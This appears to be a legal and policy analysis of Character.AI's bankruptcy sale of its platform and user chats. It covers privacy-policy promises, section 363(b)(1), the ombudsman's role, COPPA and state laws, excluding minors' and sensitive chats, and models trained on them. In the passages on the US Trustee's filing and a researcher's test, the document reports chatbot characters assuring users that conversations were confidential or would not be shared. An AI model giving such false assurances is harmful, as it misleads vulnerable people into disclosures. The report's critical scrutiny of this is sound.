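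The number of accounts also includes only those in the United States. If the sale includes accounts from other countries, the price per account is even lower.

The business loses money, and its legal exposure had already discouraged other buyers. Both problems reduce the price of the whole platform, so a low price doesn't mean that the chats are harmless or that users place little value on their privacy. The 48 cents also doesn't measure the harm to a person whose conversation about suicide became public.

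The auction gives some evidence about the cost of privacy conditions. The final price was far above the opening bid even though the deal excludes minors' accounts, so those accounts were evidently not essential to the buyer. But the bidders were also competing with one another, and the company has not disclosed when it agreed to the exclusion. The price therefore does not show how much Smirks and Pangs would have paid with minors' data included, or how much less it would pay if its use of adults' chats were limited.

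### The company's defense of the deal

Several reports described the deal mainly as a purchase of data. Dupré, for example, wrote that Smirks and Pangs was seeking to buy Character.AI's data for $10 million. In its December 2 announcement, the company replied that the deal is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs is buying Character.AI to keep the platform running and the chats will move with it.

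The list of assets supports this description. A firm that wanted only the conversations would have little use for dozens of server and infrastructure contracts, little reason to pay the overdue bills on them, and no need for the brand or the apps. A new owner without the old chats would offer a much poorer service to someone who has talked with the same character for months.

However, the states' objection applies whether or not the buyer is a data broker. An operator can use the chats to run the service, train new models and target advertisements, and can later sell the business or the data. The November contract prohibited none of this, though general law still applied. The inclusion of advertising data and accounts suggests that the new owner will want advertising income, as the old one did.

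Continuity is also a better reason for transferring some data than other data. It clearly applies to people who still use the app, but it is less persuasive for accounts abandoned years ago, whose chats the new owner would keep in case the users returned. Risk scores do not help flagged users find their old conversations, although a responsible operator could use the scores to protect people in danger.

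The seller's announcement adds that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI. The attorneys general would dispute that these standards are high, since some have sued the company over its standards. The statement does not mention model training, resale or deletion, and the seller will no longer control the platform after closing.

Even if Smirks and Pangs already intends to follow the existing privacy policy, it could reasonably object to a court-ordered duty to do so, because such a duty is harder to change than a company policy and exposes the company to penalties for mistakes. It might also want to change how the service earns money, because the present business loses so much. The states have reason to distrust a general commitment from a new company that asked for an order with no duties beyond those it had accepted.

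### The status of court approval

The court had not approved the sale as of December 6, so Character Technologies still owned the platform and the chats. Headlines announcing that Character.AI had been "sold", and Faisal's statement that it "has a new owner", were premature, as the articles make clear further down.

North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said in a November 30 statement reported by Bot Mutiny that the consumer privacy ombudsman's review covers any proposed sale involving user accounts, chats or sensitive personal information, and extends to AI-related assets and the operation of the platform. The ombudsman can therefore comment on how a new owner would run the service as well as on the transfer of old conversations.

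At the hearing on December 7 and 8, the judge can approve the sale as proposed, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The company expects to close the sale around December 31, the deadline in the November contract. Even if the judge rules at the hearing, the company will have only about three weeks to separate the accounts of users under 18 from the rest. A dispute over conditions would shorten that period unless the parties agreed to extend the deadline.

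## Whether a promise not to sell data binds a bankrupt company

The broadest claim by the attorneys general is that state law bars Character Technologies from selling users' personal information at all. If the judge agrees, leaving minors' accounts out of the sale won't be enough, because the company could not sell adults' chats either. The argument has four premises:

1. In its privacy policy, the company told users that it would not sell their personal information for money.
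2. The deal with Smirks and Pangs is such a sale.
3. State and federal law forbid a company to break that promise.
4. Bankruptcy does not release the company from those laws.

The states need all four to stop the sale of the data, but they need less to win conditions on it. This is because the Bankruptcy Code requires a judge to weigh the circumstances of some data sales even when nobody has shown that the sale would break the law.

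### What the company promised

Constantin (2026), in *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI’s plan to auction users’ chats*, reports that the states quoted a one-line promise from the privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

The policy also has a "Business Transfers" clause. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the July 1, 2026 version from a court filing. The clause begins, "We may disclose certain information, in connection with or during negotiations or closing", and then lists mergers, financing, asset sales and the purchase of all or part of the business. The company argues that its policy permits the sale.

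In an objection dated October 27, the US Trustee called the language "ambiguous" because it mentions only disclosing personally identifiable information, not transferring or selling it. Disclosing information means letting somebody see it. The mention of negotiations fits that meaning, since a bidder needs to see some of what it would be buying before deciding what to offer. A buyer also controls the data afterwards and can use it in its own business. The clause also doesn't specify what "certain information" means, which could be anything from a count of accounts to every chat.

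The company's reading has some support. The heading uses "transfers", and the clause covers the closing of a deal, when a buyer normally receives the assets. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, quotes Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Saubestre wants stronger protection for users, but she too reads the policy as reserving a right to disclose their data when the company or its assets are sold.

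The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in 2025, had a much clearer clause than Character.AI's. Its policy allowed personal data to be "accessed, sold or transferred" in a bankruptcy or asset sale and applied the same privacy rules to the buyer. Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held in *In re 23andMe Holding Co.* that this language authorized a sale of customers' data with the rest of the business. Character.AI's clause does not mention selling data or the buyer's duties.

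But the 23andMe ruling also weakens the states' case. Older versions of that company's policy combined the clause on asset sales with an assurance that it did not sell individual-level information without explicit consent. Judge Walsh thought even those versions allowed the sale. A specific clause about selling the business may therefore override a general statement about not selling data. His ruling does not bind Judge Shannon in Delaware, though it deals with many of the same questions.

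The date of the policy also matters, because the company updated it on July 1, while it was trying to sell itself. The US Trustee asked it to give the court a record of earlier versions, including whether they mentioned transfers in a sale and how the company had told users about changes. ConductAtlas' *Business Transfer Disclosure*, an automated record of companies' terms, has the same wording on transfers in the version dated May 5, so the company does not seem to have added the clause in July to prepare for bankruptcy. But the company had hired a bank to find a buyer nine months before the May version, so that version doesn't show what it told users who signed up in 2023.

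Many of those users may never have seen either version. The US Trustee's filing lists about 12 million active monthly users worldwide, well below the 21 million accounts the states count in the United States alone. The company may have some of the evidence needed to resolve this. Jones writes that, according to the states' filings, the company told its proposed buyer it had records of which consents and policies applied to the data used to train each model.

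### Selling a business and selling its data

In everyday language, a company that hands over users' chats in a mostly cash deal is selling those chats. The company replies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer is acquiring a platform and the user information comes with it.

Privacy law gives the company a better argument. The phrase "monetary consideration" resembles the California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of selling, which is providing personal information to a third party for "monetary or other valuable consideration". The Act excludes most transfers that are part of the sale of a business. If the company used "sell" in this legal sense, its promise covered trading data with advertisers and data brokers, but not selling the whole company. Judge Walsh read one of 23andMe's notices similarly. He thought that a right to opt out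 of a "sale or sharing" of data might concern only website cookies and other tracking tools.

The states can answer that a privacy policy is written for ordinary people, who have no reason to know a statutory definition. Someone who read that the company did not sell personal information would probably not expect their chats to be auctioned.

Christopher Bradley, a bankruptcy scholar whom Judge Walsh quoted, compares selling data to a qualified buyer of a business with selling the company's shares. A sale of shares doesn't normally break a privacy promise, since the same company still holds the data. The comparison fits Character.AI poorly. After a sale of shares, the company would still be bound by its promises to users, but Smirks and Pangs made no promises to them, and its November contract did not require it to adopt the old policy.

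### The laws the states rely on

In a statement that Constantin quotes, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said of the planned sale, "This kind of behavior is illegal under federal and California law." The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. A statement is deceptive under the federal law if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission applied that law to a failing toy retailer's planned sale of customer data.

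Under these laws, the judge could consider chatbots' assurances as well as the policy. According to the US Trustee's filing, when a user asked about sharing, a character answered, "Not without your explicit permission." A reasonable person might have confided more after reading that reply, although the company did not issue it as a statement of policy and some users know that chatbots make things up.

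The company could object that any deception happened when users signed up, so the right remedy is a penalty. A penalty would become another claim on the bankrupt company's money and would not stop the sale. The states can reply that the company has not yet handed over the chats. If the transfer itself would break the promise, the court can still prevent it.

The states' general privacy laws help them less. In Privacy Daily's *23andMe Seeks Appointment of Data Representative in Bankruptcy Sale* (2025), lawyers at Alston & Bird explain that these laws don't count transfers in bankruptcy as data sales, so a company can transfer the data without the notice and opt-out rights that apply to ordinary sales, provided the buyer agrees to the terms of the seller's privacy policy. The November contract with Smirks and Pangs contained no such commitment, so by the lawyers' account the exemption might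 not apply.

Some statutes are more favorable to a buyer than that summary suggests. Virginia's law exempts transfers in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy in which another company takes control of the assets, without requiring the buyer to keep the old policy. California also exempts transfers to a buyer that takes control of all or part of a business, provided that the buyer's use of the information complies with the Act. A buyer that wants to use the data in ways materially inconsistent with the promises made when the company collected it must first give users prominent notice. Since January 2025, California has also required the new owner to respect opt-outs that users gave the old one.

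The platform sale probably isn't a "sale" under California's privacy act, so it does not trigger the right to opt out of one. This removes what may have seemed the states' simplest argument. Even if the right applied, it would only let adults refuse, and would not stop the company from selling the data of those who didn't.

Companies that use the exemption are still subject to laws against deception. California's version states that it does not authorize retroactive changes to a privacy policy that would violate the state's unfair competition law. The Alston & Bird lawyers also thought that laws on unfair and deceptive practices might apply to 23andMe's data. The states have to base most of their argument about adults' chats on those laws rather than on the privacy statutes.

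Nobody tested that argument in the 23andMe case. The states that opposed the sale to the end relied mainly on genetic-privacy laws, which require a customer's separate consent before certain transfers. Judge Walsh noted that they had not pursued objections under deceptive-practices laws. Most states have no equally specific consent law for chatbot conversations, so the attorneys general now depend on an argument he did not have to rule on.

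### Section 363(b)(1), step by step

Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, which permits sales like this one, restricts them when they include personally identifiable information. A judge can apply the restriction in four steps:

1. Did the company, when it offered its product or service, give individuals a policy prohibiting the transfer of this information to unaffiliated parties? If not, the restriction does not apply.
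2. Was the policy in effect on the day the company filed for bankruptcy? If not, the restriction again does not apply.
3. Is the proposed sale consistent with the policy? If so, the company has satisfied the restriction and needs no ombudsman.
4. If the sale is inconsistent with the policy, the court can still approve it after the appointment of an ombudsman, notice and a hearing. The judge must give "due consideration" to the facts, circumstances and conditions of the sale. He must also find that nobody has shown that it would violate other law.

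At the first step, the company could argue that it promised only not to sell data for money and did not rule out other transfers. That argument is unlikely to succeed on its own, because Judge Walsh described the restriction as applying to companies whose policies prohibit some transfers and allow others.

The relevant date is October 12, 2026, so the July 1 policy counts unless the company changed it again. In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman argued that each customer's rights should depend on the terms in force when that customer signed up, and that assurances elsewhere on the company's website should count too. Judge Walsh rejected both arguments because he thought Congress could not have expected a court to examine years of old policies just to decide whether to appoint someone to examine them. On his reading, a chatbot's promise of secrecy would not count as part of the policy for this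 purpose, and neither would the line about not selling data if it appeared only in an older version, though both could still be evidence of deception.

The third step depends on the ambiguous clause, and a commitment by the buyer would have helped the company most here. The American Bankruptcy Institute lists two cases, from 2009 and 2013, in which Delaware bankruptcy judges found that no ombudsman was necessary because the buyer had agreed to follow the seller's privacy policy. If an amended contract contains such an agreement, the company's position is much stronger than it was in November.

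Congress plainly allowed some sales that break a company's privacy promise, or the fourth step would have no purpose. If breaking a privacy policy were always illegal deception, a judge could never make the finding that the fourth step requires. This is a serious difficulty for the states, because the company can argue that selling data in breach of its policy must sometimes be lawful.

The states' best answer is that it depends on the terms of the sale. A sale to a buyer that adopts the old policy and gives users a real chance to leave may deceive nobody, even if the original policy prohibited the sale. A sale that ends the old promises at closing is harder to defend. With this answer, the states preserve the purpose of the fourth step but give up the claim that the company can never sell the data, which leads towards a sale with conditions.

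The wording about other law also slightly favors the company. The judge must find that "no showing was made" that the sale would be illegal, rather than that it is legal, so in practice the states must present the case against it.

### Whether bankruptcy law overrides state law

Judge Walsh gave four reasons for rejecting 23andMe's argument that its sale needed to pass only the test in section 363(b)(1), and that a permissive privacy policy therefore freed it from state law.

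- The restriction on personal data limits the power to sell. A company that satisfies it still has to satisfy the rest of the law.
- Congress added the restriction in 2005, in the same act that set rules for sales by nonprofits. It could have written a clear exemption from state law for companies selling personal data, and it did not.
- A House committee report on the 2005 bill stated that the section on customer data "does not preempt applicable nonbankruptcy law".
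- The company's theory would have strange results. If a state barred businesses from selling customer information to people convicted of identity theft, a bankrupt company with a loose privacy policy could ignore the ban.

Judge Walsh also compared two imaginary companies, one with no privacy policy and one with a policy that prohibits some transfers. Under 23andMe's theory, only the company that had made promises to its customers could ignore state law, which makes little sense.

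The Bankruptcy Code overrides many state limits when property enters the pool of assets that a bankrupt company holds for its creditors, but it has no equally broad rule for property that leaves the pool in a sale. Among other precedents, Judge Walsh cited a 1997 decision by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, for the principle that a state's ban on transferring a legal claim still applies in bankruptcy. This makes the fourth premise the strongest part of the states' argument.

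State restrictions on a sale do not always bind a bankrupt company. Section 363(l) overrides laws and contract terms that would take an asset away from a company because it is insolvent or bankrupt. Judge Walsh added that a state restriction may also fail if it directly frustrates a clear aim of Congress or if a company cannot possibly comply with it. An ordinary law against deception has little to do with insolvency, and the company could comply by changing the deal.

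Federal law requires a bankrupt company to manage and operate its property according to state law. Three states used this rule against the 23andMe sale, with little success. Judge Walsh replied that running a business differs from selling it. Character Technologies must follow state law while it operates the app, but in his view this rule does not control the sale.

### Which information the section protects

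The restriction in section 363(b)(1) applies only to "personally identifiable information", which section 101(41A) of the Bankruptcy Code defines in two parts. The first part lists a person's name, home address, electronic address (including an email address), home telephone number, Social Security number and credit card number. These items count if an individual gave them to the company to obtain a product or service mainly for personal, family or household use.

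The second part covers two kinds of information, but only when they are connected with an item on the list. The first is a birth date, birthplace or birth certificate number. The second is any other information about an identified person that, if disclosed, "will result in contacting or identifying such individual physically or electronically".

| Item | On its own | Linked to an account with the user's email address |
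|---|---|---|
| An email address | Protected | Protected |
| A chat naming the user's school | Not protected | Probably protected if the details point to one person |
| A chat with no identifying detail | Not protected | Unclear |

The definition's list includes email addresses, but whether the definition covers a mention of the user's school is less clear. A school's name alone does not identify a pupil, but a chat that also mentions a team, a teacher and an illness might. While the chat is linked to an email address, a judge could reasonably treat it as part of a record that identifies the user. Without that link, the chat appears to fall outside the definition, even if a classmate would recognize its author.

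Whether a chat with no identifying detail counts as information about an identifiable person depends on whether the judge thinks the company is disclosing the whole account record or only the chat. The account record includes an email address that identifies the user, but the chat alone doesn't identify anyone.

The statutory definition covers information that identifies someone, regardless of how private it is, so an email address qualifies but an anonymous conversation about suicide may not. The US Trustee went beyond this definition in its objection. It also mentioned "other sensitive personal information" and information about minors, and asked for an ombudsman to consider anything that users would reasonably expect to be private.

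In this sale, the gap in the definition may not matter much, because the company plans to transfer accounts and chats together. It would matter if the company offered to remove names and email addresses and sell the remaining text. As Saubestre told Smalley, several months of detailed chats can identify a person even without names. The laws against deception could still apply to those chats, but the special bankruptcy rule might not.

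### The ombudsman

The US Trustee told the court that a sale of customer data "cannot be approved absent the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman". The company replied that its policy permitted the sale and that no ombudsman was required, but that it would consent to one "under appropriate circumstances".

*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), citing the legal news service MLex, reports that Judge Shannon did not order the appointment of an ombudsman at the October 30 hearing but encouraged the company to consider one. Disney was then the only named bidder, and its bid did not appear to the US Trustee to include personal data. A buyer for the chats emerged two weeks later, which may explain why the court then required an ombudsman, though the company could also have agreed to one.

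*Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) announced the court's order on November 18 for Oregon's Department of Justice. The US Trustee filed a notice the same day appointing Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy expert. In the 23andMe case, the parties agreed to an ombudsman, and Judge Walsh later concluded that the law may not have required one, so the order doesn't prove that Judge Shannon thinks the sale breaks the privacy policy.

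Section 332 of the Bankruptcy Code sets out the job. The US Trustee must appoint a disinterested person at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman may speak at the hearing and must give the court information that helps it to weigh the sale. That information can include:

- the company's privacy policy;
- what consumers would lose or gain in privacy;
- other costs and benefits to consumers;
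- alternatives that would reduce the harm.

The ombudsman must also keep confidential any personally identifiable information she obtains. Bot Mutiny reports that North Carolina's attorney general has said the ombudsman in Character.AI's case will file reports before any assets are sold, identifying privacy problems and proposing protections.

Section 332 lets Thomson advise the judge but not veto the sale or impose terms on the buyer, and the judge can reject her advice. Judge Walsh approved the 23andMe sale without requiring each customer's separate consent, which the ombudsman in that case had recommended. Thomson also has little time. She was appointed 19 days before the rescheduled hearing, and the company announced the winning bid only five days before the hearing. In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman filed his report about six weeks after the judge ordered an appointment.

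No report or recommendation by Thomson appears to have become public by December 6. A firm conclusion that the sale violates state law would help the states make the showing they have to make, though a doubtful one would help less. In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman could not rule out a violation of state law, but Judge Walsh examined the statutes himself and approved the sale.

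## Keeping children's and sensitive chats out of the sale

Even if the judge lets Smirks and Pangs buy the platform, the attorneys general want him to exclude users' chats that "either were created when they were minors or contain sensitive data", as Hong quotes their filing. The company's promise to withhold the accounts of users under 18 meets part of that request. It does not protect adults who confided in a chatbot, and it probably misses many chats that children wrote, though 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) treats it as a clear answer to the states' concerns.

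### What the states want to exclude

The states define minors' chats by the user's age at the time and sensitive chats by their content. The two groups overlap, which gives children some extra protection. If the company doesn't notice that a user was 14, the user's chats about self-harm should still be kept out of the sale because of their content.

The definition of a sensitive chat is still unsettled. The US Trustee's examples include health and demographic data, according to Bot Mutiny. Rijo reports in *What the therapist bot heard* (2026) that the Consumer Federation of America gave a wider range of examples in a letter to Judge Shannon, including medical conditions, sexual orientation, political beliefs, money worries and conflicts at work. The federation also wrote that users had uploaded voice recordings, photos and videos.

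If the judge used the federation's list, almost any long conversation could count as sensitive, and the exclusion might remove most of the archive. A shorter list would be easier to apply but would miss some harmful disclosures, such as a chat about a parent's immigration status. He would have to choose a definition or ask the privacy ombudsman to propose one.

### The law on children's data

The states' legal case is strongest for the youngest users. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), an online service needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. State attorneys general can enforce the law in federal court. Many state privacy laws exempt data transferred in the sale of a business, but the federal COPPA rule's definition of disclosure has no explicit exception for such transfers. The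 company would therefore struggle to argue that the sale of the app alone allows it to give young children's chats to the new owner.

However, COPPA applies only to services that are directed at children or whose operators actually know that a user is a child. Character.AI set its minimum age at 13, so its records may identify few users under 13. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office alleges that the company had no effective way to keep younger children out. If so, many of the children whom COPPA protects are listed in the company's records as teenagers or adults.

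COPPA does not require a service for a general audience to investigate its users' ages. But once the service learns that a user is under 13, it must get a parent's consent or delete the child's information. This gives the company a reason not to look closely for children's chats before the sale, which is an argument for the court to order a search rather than leave the decision to the seller.

For users aged 13 to 17, the states have to rely mainly on their own laws. California's privacy act bars a business from selling the data of someone it knows to be under 16 without opt-in consent, which a parent must give for a child under 13. But the act's definition of a sale leaves out most transfers of a business.

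Colorado's law may be more useful because it imposes duties beyond the rules on sales. A 2024 amendment requires a service that knows a user's age, or "willfully disregards" it, to take reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to users under 18. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a report on Georgetown Law's website, examines what that phrase could mean for Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI. It considers signs of age such as the birth date a user declares at sign-up and age-related data in network traffic. If a company has strong evidence that a user who signed up as an adult is 14, Colorado could argue that the declared birth date does not excuse the company.

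### The law on health and other sensitive data

A conversation with a chatbot about suicidal thoughts usually doesn't have the same legal protection as a medical record, though many people would expect it to. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the firms that handle records for them, but not to a chatbot that plays a therapist.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, fits the chats better. It protects information about a person's physical or mental health even when the company holding it isn't a medical one, and it requires that person's signed authorization to sell the information. But it exempts a transfer in bankruptcy to a buyer that takes control of the business and complies with the act. The states could more easily use the law to demand commitments from Smirks and Pangs than to keep the company from getting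 any health-related chats.

Virginia and several other states also require consent to process sensitive data, and their laws count storage as processing. The exemption for business transfers is part of the definition of a sale, so it doesn't clearly remove the consent requirement. The states could argue that the buyer needs valid consent even to store the chats. The company could reply that users consented when they wrote to the characters and that their consent transfers with the account.

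The definitions leave gaps too. Virginia's covers data that reveals a health diagnosis, but someone can describe suicidal thoughts without revealing one. Connecticut's also covers health conditions.

The legal case for excluding adults' sensitive chats is therefore weaker than the case for excluding the chats of children under 13. But the states don't have to prove that every transfer of adults' sensitive chats is illegal. If the judge finds that the sale conflicts with the privacy policy, he could still make excluding those chats a condition of approving the sale under section 363(b)(1).

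### Four chats that the company's promise may miss

The promise in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* is generous to a user whom the company correctly identifies as 16, but there are difficulties with other users. For the 16-year-old, it appears to cover risk scores, IP addresses and other account records as well as chats.

Suppose a user born in June 2008 joined in September 2023, at 15, and gave her real birth date. She turned 18 in June 2026. If the company goes by her age at the time of the sale, the buyer will get her whole account, including almost three years of chats from before she turned 18. The states' exclusion would keep those chats out. To identify them, the company would only have to compare the date of each chat with her eighteenth birthday.

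There may be many users like her. If the 2.1 million accounts in the states' count were spread evenly over ages 13 to 17, about 420,000 of their owners would turn 18 each year. The count is from January 2026 or earlier, so nearly that many could have turned 18 by the planned closing and left the group whose chats the company promises to withhold. This estimate is only illustrative because the company has not published users' ages, and the number would be higher if most of them were 16 or 17. The service opened in 2022, so some people with chats from their teens are now 21 or 22.

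The states' exclusion also covers chats by children who lied about their age, because it depends on the user's real age, but someone has to discover that age before the chats can be excluded. If a 12-year-old signed up in 2024 with a birth year of 1990, the company's records show an adult, and the chats will go to the buyer unless another check corrected the records.

The third case is a 40-year-old who told a "therapist" character about suicidal thoughts. The company's promise doesn't apply to him, but the states' request would keep his chat out of the sale because of its content. He may well have believed nobody else would read it. Rijo describes a January 2026 report, enclosed with the federation's letter, for which a researcher tested the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. All five said the conversation was confidential.

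A teacher might ask a character how to help a 13-year-old pupil who harms herself, and mention the girl's name and school. The account belongs to an adult, so the company would transfer it. COPPA protects information collected from a child, so it probably doesn't cover what an adult wrote about one. The states' exclusion should cover the chat if the judge treats self-harm as sensitive even when the user is writing about someone else. The girl cannot ask for deletion because she has no account and probably doesn't know the conversation exists.

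| Chat | Under the company's promise | Under the states' request | What the company must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written at 15 by a user who is now 18 | Probably goes to the buyer | Stays out | The user's birth date and the date of the chat |
| Written by a child with an adult's declared birth date | Goes to the buyer unless another check reveals the age | Stays out | The user's real age |
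| An adult's chat about suicidal thoughts | Goes to the buyer | Stays out | The subject of the chat |
| An adult's chat about somebody else's child | Goes to the buyer | Stays out if the content counts as sensitive | The subject of the chat and whom it concerns |

The company's promise also lacks a public cutoff date. For example, a user who turns 18 on December 20 is a minor at the hearing but an adult at the planned closing. The judge could settle this, and keep out chats like the one in the first row, by ordering the company to use each user's age on the day of the chat.

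### How the company could find these chats

The declared birth date is the easiest place to start because it is already in the account record. The company can use it to calculate the user's age on any past day, but the result will be wrong if the user gave a false date.

Age assurance can correct some of those lies. When the company banned open-ended chats for minors in 2025, it also introduced a system to verify ages and sort users into age brackets, as Nolan reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). People who left the service before then presumably never went through these checks, but their chats may still be in the archive.

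An age bracket also doesn't show how old a user was at the time of a particular chat. If the system established in November 2026 that a user was over 18, she could have been 15 or 35 when she wrote a chat in 2023. The company would need her exact age, perhaps from an identity document, to apply the states' test. Age checks can also mistake a tall 16-year-old for an adult, or a young-looking adult for a minor.

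The third method is to have software classify the chats. A program could look for sensitive subjects and for signs of childhood, such as homework or a mention of eighth grade. A simple list of keywords would miss a teenager who hints at suicide without using the word. A language model could use the context, but it could still misclassify chats because much of the text on this service is fiction. An adult may play a 15-year-old in a school drama, and a character may be suicidal when the user is not. To cover everything the federation describes, the software would also need to handle voice recordings and images.

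Even a fairly accurate classifier would make many mistakes. Suppose minors secretly own 5% of the 18.9 million US accounts that remain after the company removes the 2.1 million, and the classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults' accounts. It would find about 850,000 minors' accounts and miss about 95,000. It would also flag almost 900,000 adults' accounts, so more than half of the accounts it flagged would belong to adults. These error rates are invented for the example, and the company has published none of its own.

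An adult whose chats the company wrongly withholds could prove their age and ask for them back, if the company keeps a copy for a while. But once a child's chats have reached the buyer, the court would have trouble making sure every copy came back. That is a good reason to withhold accounts when the owner's age is in doubt, although some adults would lose their chat histories at first.

The company would also have to do this in the three weeks before the planned closing. Smalley reports that customers spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, according to the US Trustee's filing. The archive must therefore be enormous. Comparing birth dates with chat dates seems feasible in that time, but sorting every conversation by subject is much less certain.

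### The privacy cost of looking

People or software must read the chats to find the most intimate ones. Employees might check samples of the software's results, and an outside contractor might receive a copy of the archive. A user who never agreed to let a new owner see a conversation about abuse may object just as much to a reviewer reading it.

The search would also create a list of users whom a program has labelled "suicidal" or "probably 14", which is much easier to misuse than millions of unsorted conversations. The company's existing risk scores could help it find dangerous chats quickly, but they show how such labels can become part of the assets for sale. If the court ordered a search, it would need to forbid the company from transferring the labels and require it to delete them afterwards.

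A court could reduce the reading by using cruder rules. The company could withhold all chats with characters that present themselves as therapists or physicians, most of which it could identify from their names and descriptions. This would protect the 40-year-old in the example, but it would miss someone who confided in a character from a fantasy story. The company could also withhold chats from accounts that nobody has used for a year or more. Their owners have the least need for an uninterrupted service, and many probably never passed the newer age checks.

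These rules would leave some sensitive chats in the sale and remove some harmless ones. They are probably still more practical than an order to find every sensitive conversation, given the short time and the risks of a full search. The remaining chats would then need to be protected by limits on how the buyer may use them.

### Models trained on the same chats

Smirks and Pangs is also buying the company's AI models. If the company trained them on children's chats, withholding or deleting the chats now wouldn't change the models, because training would already have adjusted their weights to predict that text better. A model can sometimes repeat personal details from its training data, and Jones notes that European data protection authorities have warned about this risk. Even if nobody could recover any conversations from the models, the buyer would keep the commercial benefit of the training.

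According to Jones, the attorneys general asked Judge Shannon to exclude both the sensitive data and models trained on it from the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's summary of the November objection mentions only the chats and data, so the request to exclude models has received much less attention.

Reasonable evidence indicates that users' chats were used to train some of the models. The company states in its training disclosure, which Jones cites, that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. Kentucky has accused the company of "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune" its model and of hiding facts about its use of children's data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. No court has ruled on the accusation in this bankruptcy, and the disclosure doesn't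 establish which models were trained on minors' data.

The company's switch to openly released models complicates the question. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that by 2025 the company relied on models from DeepSeek, Meta and others. Other firms did the main training of those models, so Character.AI's chats would have entered them only through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. The older models that Character.AI built itself may contain more of its users' data.

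Because the company fine-tuned open models, the buyer could download the originals, which contain no trace of the chats, and repeat the tuning on text it was allowed to use instead of starting from nothing. This would cost money and might make the characters worse for a time. If the company mixed minors' and adults' chats in every round of tuning, a strict exclusion of minors' chats could remove all of its tuned models.

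The states cite earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models. Jones describes two of them. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models built with personal information from children under 13 who used Kurbo's weight-loss program. The photo app Everalbum had to destroy models built with users' biometric data, such as measurements of their faces. Lawyers call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", and the Consumer Federation of America also mentions it in its letter to Judge Shannon.

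These cases show that the remedy is possible, but they are not close precedents for a bankruptcy sale. The companies settled with the commission over their own conduct, so no judge had to decide whether to take a model away from a buyer over a seller's objection. The Kurbo order is more relevant because it concerned children's data, but its limit at age 13 would leave out most teenagers on Character.AI.

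### The case for a pause and the cost of delay

The best argument for pausing the sale to investigate the models, as Jones proposes, is that the judge has more power over them before he signs the sale order than afterwards. After closing, the new owner could tune the models again on new data, which would make the influence of the old chats harder to separate. Section 363(m) could also make the sale difficult to undo on appeal.

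Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after using Character.AI. His mother sued the company in 2024 and later settled. Jones writes that it is still unclear whether the boy's chats remain in the dataset and whether the company trained its models on them.

The argument against a pause is that a failing chatbot company loses value quickly. Jones accepts that the court has an understandable interest in selling the assets before they degrade. During a pause, the company would continue to lose heavily each month, and users and the remaining staff who know how the systems work might leave. If both bidders withdrew because of the delay, the platform could close, with less money for creditors and no new owner to carry out any safety duties.

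A full pause therefore carries a serious risk, but the court could investigate the models without one. The ombudsman could examine the company's records of its training data before the sale closes. The judge could then exclude from the sale only the models with a clear problem, or let the buyer use them for a fixed period while it prepares replacements. A temporary license would keep the app running but would also let the buyer profit from chats that the company may have had no right to use.

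This approach depends on the quality of the records. Jones reports that the records identify the sources of the data only "in material respects", so they may have gaps. If they don't show whether a model was trained on minors' chats, the judge will have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. The company has the weaker claim to it, because it built the models and was responsible for the records.

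### What would happen to the excluded chats

The company has announced no plan for the minors' data it will withhold from the sale. If the court does nothing more, that data will stay with a company that has sold its app and has little money or staff left to guard it. The buyer is also taking over server contracts. If the withheld chats are on those servers, the company must move or erase them before the sale closes, or the buyer may gain practical control of data it did not buy.

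Another bankruptcy sale, by the furniture retailer American Signature, offers a simple model. Under the terms summarized in Bondoro's *American Signature*, the seller had to delete any customers' personal information it did not transfer, along with excluded items such as Social Security numbers, card numbers and precise location data. A retailer usually stores those items in separate fields, so it can delete them without reading any text. Character.AI could delete whole accounts the same way, but it would have to search the text of a user's chats to delete only the sensitive ones.

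Immediate deletion could also destroy evidence for the states' lawsuits, because chats may show what the characters told children. Some users may want copies of their conversations, and a bereaved parent may want copies of their child's conversations. The same records could help the ombudsman find out whether a model was trained on minors' chats.

The court could meet these needs by having an independent custodian hold a sealed copy. The custodian would give access only for litigation, for review of the models, or at the request of the user or a parent, and nobody could use the chats to run a service or train a model. The order would set a deletion date, with extensions for particular chats that a court still needed. COPPA supports such a limit for children under 13, because it lets a service keep their information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected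 it. The sale proceeds are the obvious source of money to pay the custodian, so the creditors would bear part of the cost.

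## Consent, deletion and limits on use and resale

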